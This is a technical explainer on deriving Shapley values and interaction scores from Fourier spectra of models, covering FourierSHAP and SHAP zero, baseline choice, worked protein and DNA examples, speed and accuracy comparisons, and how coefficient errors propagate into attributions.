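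The coefficients from OddSHAP can't replace a spectrum. They contain no even orders, so they can't give Shapley or Banzhaf interaction scores for pairs. The single-player coefficients can also differ from F({i}), as they did for Faith-Shap, because the regression weights some masks more than others. If the fit includes no interactions, multiplying the single-player coefficients by −2 estimates the Shapley values, not the Banzhaf values. To compute several indices from the same model runs, one can keep the fitted trees and apply the leaf formulas again, or use the coefficient list from *ProxySPEX*, which is also short enough to read and to search for the best set of players.

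## How can one spectrum explain many inputs?

We can convert the coefficients that *SPEX* or *ProxySPEX* recovers for a film review into any of the indices above, but those coefficients apply only to that review, and explaining another review takes thousands of new model runs. Gorji and colleagues instead query the model in one initial stage, store a single list of coefficients, and use it to compute Shapley values for every later input. Both groups call their list a Fourier transform, but the lists are transforms of different functions.

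### Mask spectra and input spectra

A mask spectrum is the spectrum of the value function f(S) for one fixed input, and each of its variables records whether a player is present. An input spectrum is the spectrum of the model itself, and its variables are the model's own features. For a model h with n binary features, it is the list of coefficients H(T) in

h(x) = Σ H(T) χ_T(x), summed over all T ⊆ N,

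where χ_T is the parity function from before, applied to the set of features that equal 1 in x.

For example, an invented model predicts the brightness of a protein with two possible mutations. Feature i is 1 if mutation i is present. The predictions are h(0,0) = 0, h(1,0) = 6, h(0,1) = 2 and h(1,1) = 4, so each mutation alone raises the brightness, but adding mutation 2 to mutation 1 lowers it from 6 to 4. The input spectrum is H(∅) = 3, H({1}) = −2, H({2}) = 0 and H({1,2}) = −1. These four coefficients determine the predictions for all four proteins, so we can use them to explain any of those predictions.

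The mask spectrum of the six-word review describes the classifier only on the 64 masked versions of that sentence and contains no information about sentences with other words.

An input spectrum for text would be far longer than one for DNA or proteins. If each position can hold any of q letters, the effects of single positions alone can require q − 1 coefficients per position, which is 3 for DNA, 19 for proteins, and 49,999 for a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The methods in this section therefore explain models of tabular data and biological sequences, while *SPEX* works on one prompt at a time.

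### Which models have short input spectra

Applying the previous section's recursion to a decision tree itself, instead of to a proxy, gives the exact input spectrum. For neural networks, Gorji and colleagues rely on a theory called spectral bias. A very wide, fully connected network with binary inputs and random initial weights behaves like a random mixture of parity functions. Yang and Salman showed in 2019 that the mixture weights shrink as the order rises, within the even orders and within the odd orders. Related theory extends the result to trained networks in the limit of infinite width, and Gorji and colleagues cite experiments on networks of ordinary size that are consistent with it.

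The theory doesn't cover transformers, and a low-order spectrum can still have many coefficients. A model with 236 features, the number in one of the protein datasets, has 2,162,940 possible coefficients of order three. The method also needs most of these to be close to zero. If they are, sparse-transform algorithms can find k coefficients with a number of model queries proportional to n·k, where n is the number of features.

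### One input and one baseline

To explain an input x* with Shapley values, we have to choose what replaces the absent features. The simplest choice is a fixed baseline input x'. The value f(S) is then the model's output on an input that takes the features in S from x* and the rest from x'.

Let V be the set of coordinates where x* and x' differ. A coordinate outside V has the same value whether we keep it or replace it, so it is a player with no effect, and its score is 0.

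Now start from the baseline and add the players in S one at a time. Each player in V flips one bit of the input. If that bit belongs to T, the flip reverses the sign of χ_T, and otherwise χ_T stays the same. The value of χ_T on the hybrid input is therefore

χ_T(x') · (−1)^|S∩T∩V|.

As a function of S, this is the parity function of the set T∩V, multiplied by a fixed sign. All input coefficients whose sets have the same members in V therefore add up to one mask coefficient:

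F(R) = Σ H(T) χ_T(x'), summed over all T with T∩V = R.

In the protein example, suppose we explain (1,1) with the baseline (1,0). Only coordinate 2 differs, so V = {2}. The sets {2} and {1,2} both intersect V in {2}, so F({2}) = H({2}) − H({1,2}) = 0 + 1 = 1. H({1,2}) is subtracted because the baseline has exactly one 1 among coordinates 1 and 2. The definition gives the same value: subtracting the output with mutation 2 from the output without it, then halving, gives (6 − 4)/2 = 1.

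The two spectra coincide when x* is all ones and x' is all zeros, because V then contains every coordinate and every sign is +1. So the running game from the earlier sections can be read both ways.

The odd-order formula for the Shapley value now gives, for any i in V,

φ(i) = −2 · Σ H(T) χ_T(x') / |T∩V|, summed over all T that contain i and for which |T∩V| is odd.

For a single parity function, this is Lemma 1 of Gorji and colleagues, and for the whole model it is their Theorem 2 with one background input. They prove the lemma differently, by counting the positive and negative terms that cancel in the definition of the Shapley value. They also write |T∩V| as |A| + 1, where A is the set of differing coordinates of T other than i.

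With the baseline (1,0), the formula gives φ(2) = −2 and φ(1) = 0. The −2 comes entirely from H({1,2}), an input coefficient of even order. A coefficient H(T) can contribute only if the two inputs differ in an odd number of the coordinates in T, and that number changes with the baseline. An input spectrum therefore needs its even orders if we want to reuse it, although a mask spectrum doesn't need them if we only want Shapley values.

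### Averaging over a background dataset

A single baseline is often hard to justify, so people often define f(S) as the average output over a set D of real inputs, each used as a baseline. Shapley values are linear, so the Shapley values of this averaged game are the average of the values for each baseline in D. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) applies the same decomposition to chains of models, where one model's output is another's input.

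The result is easier to interpret if we express the sign in terms of x* instead of x'. When an odd number of bits in T differ, χ_T(x') = −χ_T(x*), so

φ(i) = 2 · Σ H(T) χ_T(x*) · w_i(T), summed over all T that contain i.

The weight w_i(T) is an average over the background inputs. An input adds 1/|T∩V| if it differs from x* at i and at an odd number of coordinates in T, and 0 otherwise. The weights are never negative, so the choice of background can change the size of a coefficient's contribution but can't reverse its sign. When T is a pair {i, j}, the weight in player i's score is the share of background inputs that differ from x* at i but match it at j.

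Computing all n scores takes on the order of n·|D|·k operations, where k is the number of coefficients. With 40 features, 100 background inputs and 1,000 coefficients, this means about 4 million operations and no model runs. Much of this work is avoidable when the orders are low, because H(T) contributes only to the scores of features in T. One of the implementations by Gorji and colleagues therefore skips the other features.

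The formula can also reduce computation for large backgrounds, because a background input affects the contribution of H(T) only through its values at the coordinates in T. If T has three members, there are eight possible patterns, so a program can count how often each pattern occurs in D and reuse the counts for every explained input.

The background can change without a new fit to the model. This is an advantage over FastSHAP, which trains a neural network to output Shapley values directly for one background and has to retrain it for another.

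### A missing factor in the published formula

Gorji and colleagues expand the model as

h(x) = (1/√(2^n)) · Σ ĥ(T) χ_T(x),

so their coefficients ĥ(T) are √(2^n) times the H(T) above. Their lemma gives the Shapley values of χ_T itself. By linearity, the formula for the whole model should therefore include the factor 1/√(2^n), but Theorem 2 as printed does not.

A one-feature model with h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1 shows the effect. The score for x* = 1 with baseline 0 must be 1. In the paper's scaling, the first-order coefficient is −1/√2, so the printed formula gives −2 · 1 · (−1/√2) = √2. The scores would be about 90 times too large for 13 features and about a million times too large for 40.

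The mistake appears to be only in the notation, since Gorji and colleagues found that their results matched scores computed from the definition on a protein dataset with 13 binary features. Anyone implementing the paper's theorem should either divide by √(2^n) or use coefficients from an unscaled expansion. The scores should sum to h(x*) minus the average output on the background, which is a simple test of the scale.

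### Averaging uniformly over all inputs

The formula becomes much simpler if the background contains every possible input once, so that each missing feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Consider a single parity function χ_T. If S contains all of T, the features that matter are fixed, and the average is χ_T(x). If any member of T is missing, that feature takes the values 0 and 1 equally often, and the positive and negative terms cancel. The averaged game is therefore

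f(S) = Σ H(T) χ_T(x), summed over all T ⊆ S.

This has exactly the form of a Möbius expansion. The Möbius coefficient of T is the model's Fourier term for T, evaluated at x. Dividing each coefficient equally among its members gives the Shapley values:

φ(i) = Σ H(T) χ_T(x) / |T|, summed over all T that contain i.

Coefficients H(T) of every order, including even orders, now contribute to the Shapley values. The odd-order rule still holds for the mask spectrum of the averaged game, but the H(T) are no longer the Fourier coefficients of that game. For the protein (1,1), the Shapley values are 2 − 1/2 = 1.5 for mutation 1 and 0 − 1/2 = −0.5 for mutation 2. They sum to 1, which is the prediction of 4 minus the average prediction of 3.

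The background formula gives the same result. Under a uniform background, T∩V is equally likely to be any subset of T. Each odd-sized subset that contains i contributes 1/|T∩V|, the others contribute zero, and averaging over all subsets gives w_i(T) = 1/(2|T|). This replaces the sum over the background, so the amount of computation no longer includes the factor |D|.

The same argument works for sequences over q letters. Number the letters 0 to q − 1 and let ω = e^(2πi/q), where i is the imaginary unit. Each coefficient H(y) then belongs to a list y of n numbers between 0 and q − 1, and its basis function is ω^⟨x,y⟩, where ⟨x,y⟩ is the sum of the products x_j·y_j. For q = 2, ω is −1 and the basis functions are the parity functions again. The order of a coefficient is the number of nonzero entries in y. At a position with y_j ≠ 0, the values of the basis function over all q letters sum to zero,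 so averaging a missing position removes the term as before. Position j's Shapley value is

φ(j) = Σ H(y) ω^⟨x,y⟩ / (order of y), summed over all y with y_j ≠ 0.

The individual terms can be complex numbers, but the imaginary parts cancel if the model's outputs are real.

For example, suppose a model of one DNA letter outputs 8 for A and 0 for C, G and T. If A is numbered 0, all four Fourier coefficients are 2. The three coefficients with y ≠ 0 each add 2 to A's score, so the score is 6, which equals the prediction of 8 minus the average prediction of 2.

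### SHAP zero

SHAP zero uses this kind of averaging to explain models of DNA and protein sequences, but it takes more steps to reach the Shapley values. Tsui, Musharaf and colleagues described the method in *SHAP zero Explains Biological Sequence Models with Near-zero Marginal Cost* (2024) and published it at NeurIPS in 2025. One of the models they explain is TIGER, which scores 26-letter target sequences for guide RNAs. There are about 4.5 quadrillion such sequences, so the input spectrum has to be estimated from a small sample.

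The initial stage requires a number of samples proportional to s·n², where s is the number of coefficients. SHAP zero queries the model on structured subsets of sequences, which sums the coefficients in known groups. When a group contains only one large coefficient, the algorithm identifies it and subtracts it from the other groups, which often isolates the next one.

For each sequence x that needs an explanation, the method then has two steps:

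1. Convert the Fourier coefficients into a q-ary Möbius transform around x. Each of its coefficients M(k) belongs to a pattern of substitutions k, where k_j is how far to shift the letter at position j, and 0 means no change.
2. Convert the M(k) into Shapley values or Faith-Shap scores.

For a single substitution, M(k) is the output after the change minus the output before it. For two substitutions, it is the joint effect minus the separate effects. The general definition is an alternating sum of the outputs on x with every subset of the substitutions in k. The Shapley value is then

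φ(j) = −Σ M(k) / (|k| · q^|k|), summed over all k that change position j,

where |k| is the number of positions that k changes. The minus sign is there because M(k) measures the effect of replacing the letters of x, while the Shapley value measures the effect of having them.

We can apply this to the protein (1,1), with q = 2. Removing mutation 1 changes the output from 4 to 2, so its coefficient M is −2. Removing mutation 2 changes it from 4 to 6, so its M is 2. The joint coefficient is 0 − 2 − 6 + 4 = −4. Mutation 1's score is −(−2/2 − 4/8) = 1.5 and mutation 2's is −(2/2 − 4/8) = −0.5, the same as before.

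Tsui and colleagues give the computational complexity of the first conversion as s²(2q)^ℓ per sequence, where ℓ is the highest order. This doesn't depend on sequence length, and they consider ℓ to be at most 5 in practice. But for ℓ = 5, (2q)^ℓ is 32,768 for DNA and about 102 million for proteins, before multiplying by s².

The direct formula for φ(j) in the previous subsection needs at most about s·ℓ operations for all positions together. It is derived from the value function, separately from the theorems of Tsui and colleagues, but their formulas also imply it. Substituting their first conversion into the second gives, for each position where y_j ≠ 0, a sum of (ω^(k_j·y_j) − 1)/q over the q − 1 possible substitutions at that position. This sum is always −1, so the powers of q cancel and leave one term for each Fourier coefficient. The stated cost of the longer calculation, which uses both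 conversions, is an upper bound on that calculation and doesn't measure the software's speed or the inherent difficulty of the problem.

The intermediate coefficients are still useful for other questions. A Shapley value averages over all the letters that could replace the current one, while M(k) gives the effect of particular replacements, which a biologist would need to know when choosing which mutation to make.

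SHAP zero reports interactions as Faith-Shap scores at the highest order in the spectrum. At that order, Faith-Shap equals the Möbius coefficient, so the score of a set of positions is the sum of H(y) ω^⟨x,y⟩ over all y that are nonzero at exactly those positions. But if we want only single and pair scores from a spectrum with higher orders, we need the full Faith-Shap formula.

### The choice of baseline

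The attributions for a single prediction can vary widely with the baseline, even though the input spectrum stays the same. The table shows six explanations of the prediction h(1,1) = 4. With only two players, the pair interaction is the same under every index.

| What replaces missing features | f(∅) | Mutation 1 | Mutation 2 | Pair interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The protein (0,0) | 0 | 4 | 0 | −4 |
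| The protein (1,0) | 6 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| The protein (0,1) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Background of (0,0) and (1,1) | 2 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Uniform average | 3 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Conditional average, if only (0,0) and (1,1) occur | 2 | 1 | 1 | −2 |

Mutation 2 gets a score of 0, −2, −0.5 or 1. With the baseline (0,0), it adds 2 if it is added first and subtracts 2 if it is added second, so its score is zero. With (1,0), mutation 1 is always present, so mutation 2 has only its harmful effect and scores −2. The uniform scores, including mutation 2's −0.5, are averages over all four baselines. One of these is (1,1) itself, which gives both mutations a score of zero.

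All the rows are correct, but each is based on a different comparison. To explain why the double mutant is brighter than the original protein, a biologist should use (0,0). Uniform averaging compares the double mutant with a random sequence. For a real protein, most random sequences presumably don't fold or function, so this comparison may be of little biological interest even when the arithmetic is exact.

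The simple formula requires only that the positions be independent and that the basis functions average to zero at each position. When some letters are more frequent than others, the terms involving missing positions still cancel if the basis is chosen to fit the actual letter frequencies.

### Dependent features

If the features depend on each other, the background formula evaluates the model on inputs that may never occur. Suppose the two mutations always appear together, so the data contain only (0,0) and (1,1). The fourth row of the table still uses the predictions for (1,0) and (0,1), because it combines features from different proteins. Those predictions may be wrong, because the data contain no examples of these inputs.

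Enouen and Liu instead use the conditional average over plausible values. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced SHAP, defines the scores in the same way. Since either mutation implies the other, f under this average is 4 as soon as one is known, and each gets a score of 1. Gorji and colleagues point out that Kernel SHAP, an estimation method from the same paper, was meant to approximate these conditional scores but actually computes the scores based on separate replacement. They blame this mismatch for much of the confusion about the two definitions.

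Researchers disagree about which definition is better. Janzing and colleagues argued in 2020 that conditional scores should be abandoned, because a feature the model doesn't use can get a nonzero score if it is correlated with one it does. Chen and colleagues replied that both are worth having, since replacement is "true to the model" and conditioning is "true to the data". The argument for replacement seems stronger if the goal is to understand what a model computes. In a loan application, replacement shows which feature would have to change to alter the model's decision, whereas a conditional score shows how much learning a feature's value helps us predict that decision.

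The closed formulas cover only replacement, which determines the choice in practice. A conditional average of χ_T depends on the joint distribution of all the features, so the term no longer vanishes when a member of T is missing. Gorji and colleagues leave conditional averaging to future work.

### Binary and one-hot features

Features are often not binary, and converting them to binary can lose information or create impossible inputs. Both problems occur in the protein datasets that Gorji and colleagues use.

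One dataset covers a green fluorescent protein with 236 positions. Gorji and colleagues reduce each position to one bit that records whether it is mutated. This turns 54,024 distinct sequences into 49,089 distinct binary inputs, so some different proteins share the same input. No explanation of the resulting model can show which replacement amino acid mattered.

Another dataset, GB1, varies only four positions but one-hot encodes the amino acid at each. Every position has 20 bits, one per amino acid, and exactly one should be 1. The 80 bits allow about 10²⁴ inputs, of which 160,000 are real proteins. A uniformly random input is therefore almost certain to be meaningless, and averaging uniformly over the bits would describe the model's behaviour on such inputs. If the spectrum is only approximate, its accuracy on random inputs also shows little about its accuracy on real proteins, a problem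 that an exact tree spectrum doesn't have.

A fixed baseline has a milder version of this problem. If two GB1 proteins differ at all four positions, they differ in eight bits, because replacing an amino acid turns one bit off and another on. Taking each of these bits from either protein gives 256 combinations, but only 16 have exactly one amino acid at every position.

We can use the input spectrum without evaluating invalid hybrids if we treat positions as the players and flip both bits of a position together. Flipping a position then changes the sign of the parity function of T only if T contains exactly one of that position's two bits. So H(T) contributes to the mask coefficient of the set of positions where T contains exactly one bit, with the sign χ_T(x') as before. Applying the Shapley formula to these new coefficients gives scores that depend only on valid sequences. Adding up the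 bit scores for each position would not generally give the same result, because merging players can change Shapley values.

The q-letter transform in SHAP zero directly uses positions as players, and every combination of letters is a valid string. But the numbering of the letters is arbitrary, and a different numbering can spread the same effect over more or fewer coefficients. The uniform Shapley values don't change, but they may be easier or harder to estimate with a sparse-transform algorithm.

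Continuous features must be divided into bins before any of these methods can use them. For trees, Gorji and colleagues suggest one binary feature for each threshold in the model. This preserves the predictions exactly, but it again creates impossible inputs, such as a value above 5 but not above 3.

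## How much time do reusable spectra save, and how accurate are they?

The time an input spectrum saves depends on how many inputs someone wants to explain, because all the model queries come at the start. Gorji and colleagues exclude the time for recovering the spectrum from the speedups they report for their method, FourierSHAP. Tsui and colleagues include that time for SHAP zero and divide it among the sequences they explain.

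### FourierSHAP on small networks and tree ensembles

Gorji and colleagues used four datasets. Three are about proteins. Entacmaea has 13 binary features, GB1 has 80 and avGFP has 236. The fourth, SGEMM, records how long a graphics processor takes to multiply matrices under different settings, which they encode as 40 binary features. They trained neural networks with three hidden layers of 300 neurons on Entacmaea and SGEMM, and tree ensembles on GB1 and avGFP.

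The usual alternative is KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by fitting a weighted regression to a sample of feature subsets and requires new model runs for every input. LinRegShap is a variant with less sampling noise. Once the spectrum was available, FourierSHAP was 10 to 10,000 times as fast as LinRegShap, depending on the dataset and how many coefficients it kept.

Gorji and colleagues give running times for a larger test on SGEMM:

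| Inputs explained | Background inputs | KernelSHAP | FourierSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 35 s | 0.014 s |
| 100 | 400 | 133 s | 0.057 s |
| 400 | 100 | 69 s | 0.053 s |
| 400 | 400 | 265 s | 0.213 s |

FourierSHAP is about 1,200 to 2,500 times as fast in these tests, but the times don't include recovering the spectrum. Gorji and colleagues plot the recovery time separately and say it is typically the largest part of the computation. With 400 inputs and 400 background inputs, FourierSHAP saves time overall only if recovering the spectrum takes less than about four and a half minutes.

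FourierSHAP's speedup also depends on the settings used for KernelSHAP. On GB1, KernelSHAP took 19.5 seconds with its default number of subsets and had an R² of 0.999 against a reference that used ten times as many. With a tenth of the default number, it took 5.4 seconds and had an R² of 0.991. If an R² of 0.99 is enough, KernelSHAP can therefore run 3.6 times as fast, which reduces FourierSHAP's speedup by the same factor.

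Entacmaea has only 8,192 possible inputs, so one could run the model on all of them and store the outputs in a table. With ten background inputs, KernelSHAP's default settings allow about 20,700 model runs for a single explanation. A large speedup on this dataset therefore comes from storing the model's outputs in some form, and a plain table would provide much of the same speedup.

Gorji and colleagues also compared FourierSHAP with DeepLift, which propagates differences from a baseline input back through a network's layers and so needs access to the network's internals. FourierSHAP was more accurate and 10 to 100 times as fast, again not counting the initial stage. They used DeepLift's default settings, which may not be its most accurate. In a test on DNA sequences, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm* (2019) found that DeepLift was the most accurate method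 of its kind when it used a combination of rules recommended for the network being tested.

### Tree ensembles with known structure

If the structure of a tree ensemble is available, FourierSHAP can extract the spectrum without querying the model. The relevant comparison is then with TreeSHAP, an exact algorithm for trees, and several faster versions of it, including one for graphics processors. Gorji and colleagues trained random forests of 20 trees with maximum depths from 3 to 8, and explained 100 inputs using 100 background inputs.

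On Entacmaea and SGEMM, FourierSHAP was at least an order of magnitude faster than TreeSHAP at every depth. On GB1 and avGFP, its advantage shrank as the trees got deeper. This fits the earlier bound on the number of coefficients, which rises from 22 for a tree of depth three to 21,846 for a tree of depth eight, or about 437,000 for 20 trees of depth eight. Entacmaea has 13 binary features, so a model of it has at most 8,192 coefficients, however many trees it contains. This may be why the advantage persisted there.

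The resulting scores are very close to TreeSHAP's but not identical, with an R² of at least 0.99. Gorji and colleagues describe them as identical, but they explain in the appendix that they removed small coefficients before computing the scores, keeping at least 99.95% of the spectral energy.

### SHAP zero on DNA and RNA models

Tsui and colleagues tested SHAP zero on TIGER, the guide RNA model described earlier, and on inDelphi, which predicts how cells repair DNA after a cut. They compared SHAP zero with KernelSHAP for single positions and with SHAP-IQ, a sampling method, for interactions. The times are per sequence, and SHAP zero's include the initial stage.

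| | TIGER | inDelphi |
|---|---|---|
| Positions per sequence | 26 | 40 |
| Sequences explained | 1,038 | 134 |
| SHAP zero | 6.5 s | 40 min |
| KernelSHAP | 109 s | 55 min |
| SHAP-IQ | about 2 h | 37 h |
| Correlation of SHAP zero with KernelSHAP | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| R² of the spectral surrogate | 0.55 | 0.82 |

SHAP zero took just under two hours for all the TIGER sequences, while KernelSHAP took about 31 hours. On inDelphi, SHAP zero took 3.7 days and KernelSHAP took 5.1 days, a much smaller relative saving.

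SHAP zero has a greater advantage when interactions are needed. KernelSHAP gives only single-player scores, while SHAP zero computes both those scores and interactions from the same spectrum. SHAP zero was about 1,100 times as fast as SHAP-IQ on TIGER and 56 times as fast on inDelphi. The SHAP-IQ total for TIGER, more than 80 days for interactions up to order three, is a projection.

The surrogate for TIGER leaves 45% of the variance in TIGER's outputs unexplained, although it predicted held-out sequences better than models with only single or pair effects. The features that SHAP zero identified are biologically plausible. In TIGER, they include the proportion of the letters G and C in the seed region, a part of the guide important for binding. In inDelphi, they include microhomologies, short matching sequences on either side of a cut that cells can use to rejoin the DNA. This supports the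 method, but it is weaker evidence than a numerical comparison, because a list with plausible patterns can also contain errors.

### The break-even point

Let C be the one-time cost of recovering the spectrum, m the time for each explanation after that, and b the time per explanation with the alternative method. Explaining N inputs takes C + N·m with the spectrum and N·b without it. The two are equal when

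N = C / (b − m).

The speedup after N explanations is b / (C/N + m). As N grows, it approaches b/m, the kind of ratio Gorji and colleagues report.

For TIGER, Tsui and colleagues give a break-even point of 61 explanations. KernelSHAP takes 109 seconds per sequence, so if m is close to zero, C is about 61 · 109 = 6,649 seconds. Dividing C by the 1,038 sequences gives 6.4 seconds each, which is nearly all of the reported 6.5 seconds, so explaining a new sequence must take very little time.

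By the same reasoning, if nearly all of inDelphi's 40 minutes per sequence comes from the initial stage, C is about 134 · 40 = 5,360 minutes, or 89 hours.

| Model | One-time cost | Alternative, per explanation | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIGER | 1.8 h | KernelSHAP, 109 s | 61 |
| TIGER | 1.8 h | SHAP-IQ, about 2 h | about 1 |
| inDelphi | 89 h | KernelSHAP, 55 min | about 98 |
| inDelphi | 89 h | SHAP-IQ, 37 h | 3 |

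The break-even points against KernelSHAP are fairly similar, although KernelSHAP took 30 times as long per sequence on inDelphi as on TIGER. If model runs take up most of the time in both methods, a slower model increases C and b by the same factor, so the break-even point stays about the same. The saving on inDelphi is thus small mainly because the test used only 134 sequences, slightly more than the break-even number. The TIGER test used 17 times its break-even number.

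The break-even point also depends on how many background inputs KernelSHAP uses. It runs the model on every sampled subset combined with every background input, so its running time is roughly proportional to the number of background inputs. Tsui and colleagues used 30 background sequences. With ten, KernelSHAP would have taken about a third as long on TIGER, and the break-even point would have been about 180 sequences.

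Reusable spectra have less of a speed advantage over fast white-box methods. Tsui and colleagues put the break-even point against DeepSHAP, which combines DeepLift with Shapley values, at about 25,000 sequences. DeepSHAP would be faster for a dataset the size of TIGER's, if the model's internals are accessible and single-position scores are enough.

On SGEMM, KernelSHAP took 265 seconds to compute 400 explanations, or 0.66 seconds each. FourierSHAP therefore has to produce about 91 explanations to make up for each minute spent recovering the spectrum. Some industrial uses need far more. Gorji and colleagues cite applications such as feed ranking and ad targeting, which can require explanations for hundreds of millions of inputs. But a spectrum describes one version of a model, so a company that retrains its model every day has to recover the spectrum again each time.

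### How reliable are the reference values?

To measure an attribution method's accuracy, we need correct attributions to compare it with, and these are usually unavailable for neural networks. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) shows that computing exact SHAP values for networks with sigmoid activations is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. For decision trees, the computation is tractable. The hardness result doesn't contradict the closed formulas, because it covers all networks of this type, including those whose spectra are too long to use.

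Gorji and colleagues used KernelSHAP as the reference and increased the number of subsets until the scores stopped changing. On GB1, the scores from twice the default number of subsets matched those from ten times the default, with an R² of 1.0 to the reported precision. On Entacmaea, KernelSHAP also matched the exact scores mentioned earlier. These checks make the reference fairly convincing, although only the Entacmaea check uses exact values. TreeSHAP could also have provided an exact reference for the two tree ensembles.

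Other problems need far more samples. To get converged reference values for 200-letter DNA sequences, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm* used about 800,000 sampling iterations per sequence. With slower models, researchers often have to use fewer. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) used KernelSHAP to measure how 100 adjectives affect the answers of five language models. Even with only 200 sampled subsets for each of 285 questions, this took 285,000 model calls. This was enough to identify the adjectives with the strongest effects, but the estimates for those in the middle of the range were noisier.

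Noise in the reference scores lowers a method's correlation with them, even if the method is exact. For example, if the reference scores are the true scores plus independent noise with a third of their variance, an exact method's correlation with the reference is only 1/√(4/3), or about 0.87. The correlations of 0.83 and 0.84 for SHAP zero could therefore understate its accuracy.

They could also overstate it, because correlation ignores scale. For example, the factor missing from the published FourierSHAP formula would not change the correlation, though the R² that Gorji and colleagues use would reveal the error. FourierSHAP and SHAP zero therefore cannot be ranked by comparing the R² of one with the correlation of the other.

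### Disagreement without error

SHAP zero and its KernelSHAP baseline also compute different quantities, so their scores would differ even if both methods were exact. When a position is missing, SHAP zero averages over all letters equally, while the KernelSHAP baseline took the missing letters from 30 training sequences.

Suppose a model reads two DNA letters and adds 8 to its output for each A. Half of the background sequences have an A at position 1, and none have one at position 2. Because the model is additive, each position's Shapley value is its contribution minus its average contribution across the background sequences.

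| Sequence | Uniform average, positions 1 and 2 | Background average, positions 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AA | 6, 6 | 4, 8 |
| CC | −2, −2 | −4, 0 |

All eight scores are exact, yet the correlation between the uniform scores and the background scores is 0.89. In the sequence AA, position 2 appears to matter more than position 1 only under the background scores. A correlation of 0.83 could therefore come from estimation errors, the choice of background, or both.

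A small background also adds sampling noise. Even if the 30 sequences were drawn uniformly at random, the share of A at a given position would have an expected value of 25% and a standard error of 8 percentage points. Running KernelSHAP with a large sample of uniformly random sequences would remove most of the difference between the quantities the two methods compute, and the remaining disagreement would be a better measure of SHAP zero's error.

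### Learning the attributions directly

FastSHAP, the neural network that outputs Shapley values directly, also takes time up front because it must be trained once. Gorji and colleagues trained FastSHAP networks with two, four and six layers. At similar speeds, FourierSHAP was more accurate on three of the four datasets. FourierSHAP also became more accurate as it kept more coefficients, but adding layers to FastSHAP didn't reliably improve its accuracy.

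This comparison leaves out the one-time setup time of both methods. Training one FastSHAP network took between 2 and 249 minutes, depending on the dataset, the background and the size of the network. Gorji and colleagues report that recovering a spectrum took considerably less time. On SGEMM with 40 background inputs, the four-layer network took 128 minutes to train, while KernelSHAP took about 0.45 seconds per explanation. FastSHAP therefore saves time over KernelSHAP only after about 17,000 explanations per background.

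FastSHAP did much worse in the tests by Tsui and colleagues, with correlations of −0.39 and 0.08, compared with 0.83 and 0.84 for SHAP zero. Scores this inaccurate are useless, even if the network produces them quickly. The difference in backgrounds is unlikely to explain such a large gap. But the results from Gorji and colleagues suggest that FastSHAP can work well on some problems, so these two poor results don't rule it out.

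The first stage of the spectral method is easier to check than FastSHAP. The spectrum predicts the model's outputs, so one can run the model on new inputs and compare. FastSHAP outputs only attributions, and measuring their accuracy directly requires computing reference Shapley values, the slow step that FastSHAP is meant to replace.

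## How do errors in the coefficients reach the attributions?

Converting coefficients into attributions adds no error beyond rounding. Gorji and colleagues make this point about FourierSHAP, whose scores are exact whenever the spectrum is exact. Any other error in an attribution therefore comes from the coefficients, and the formulas in the earlier sections show how an error in each coefficient changes the attributions.

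Let F̂(T) be the estimated coefficient of T, with F̂(T) = 0 for any set missing from the list, and let ε(T) = F̂(T) − F(T) be its error. Because the conversions are linear, the error in a score is the same formula applied to ε:

- Shapley value of i: −2 · Σ ε(T)/|T|, summed over all odd-sized T that contain i.
- Banzhaf interaction of S: (−2)^|S| · ε(S).
- Möbius coefficient of S: (−2)^|S| · Σ ε(T), summed over all T ⊇ S.

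The exception is the influence score, which Butler and colleagues list among the scores that can be computed from a spectrum. A player's influence is the sum of F(T)² over all T that contain the player, so an error ε(T) in a coefficient changes it by 2F(T)ε(T) + ε(T)². The squared term is never negative, so even zero-mean noise inflates the score on average. If a player belongs to ten recovered sets and each coefficient has a noise variance of 0.01, the player's influence is 0.1 too high on average.

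### Four kinds of error

The running game has no zero Fourier coefficients, so we add a fourth player who never changes the output. Every set containing player 4 then has a coefficient of 0, and nothing else changes. The table shows the effect of an error in one coefficient. The last column is the root-mean-square (RMS) error of the predicted outputs over all masks, which by Parseval's identity is the square root of Σ ε(T)².

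| Error | Shapley values of 1, 2, 3, 4 | Interaction of {1,2} | a({1,2}) | a({1,2,3}) | RMS prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.67, 4.67, 2.67, 0 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| F({1,2,3}) estimated as −0.7 | 4.47, 4.47, 2.47, 0 | 8 | 5.2 | 5.6 | 0.3 |
| {1,2,3} missed | 4, 4, 2, 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| {1,2,4} given a spurious 0.3 | 4.47, 4.47, 2.67, −0.2 | 8 | 5.2 | 8 | 0.3 |
| {1,2,3} decoded as {1,2} | 4, 4, 2, 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1.41 |

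The Banzhaf values are 4, 4, 2 and 0 in every row, because none of these errors affects a single-player coefficient.

**Noise in a found coefficient.** The true value of F({1,2,3}) is −1, so an estimate of −0.7 has an error of 0.3. This error lowers the Shapley value of each of the three players by 2 · 0.3/3 = 0.2. It changes the Möbius form much more, because it alters the coefficients of all eight subsets of {1,2,3} and lowers a({1,2,3}) by 8 · 0.3 = 2.4. The correct game is a sum of two ANDs, but the estimated game has eight nonzero Möbius coefficients, including −0.6 for each single player and 1.2 for the pairs {1,3} and {2,3}.

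Leaving out the coefficient of a set T is the same as making an error of −F(T), which here is +1. Each Shapley value falls by 2/3 and becomes equal to the corresponding Banzhaf value.

The effect of a missed coefficient on the attributions depends on the coefficient's order as well as its size. F({3}) is also −1, so missing it would cause the same RMS prediction error as missing F({1,2,3}). But only player 3's Shapley value would change, falling from 2.67 to 0.67. Missing F({1,2}) = 2 would cause twice the RMS prediction error of missing either of those coefficients, yet every Shapley value would remain correct, though the pair's interaction would fall from 8 to 0.

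A spurious coefficient affects the attributions through the same arithmetic as noise, but it can also give a score to a player with no effect. If player 4 is such a dummy, a spurious coefficient of 0.3 on {1,2,4} gives it a Shapley value of −0.2. The same coefficient on {3,4} would leave all Shapley values unchanged but create an interaction of 1.2 between player 4 and player 3, which does have an effect.

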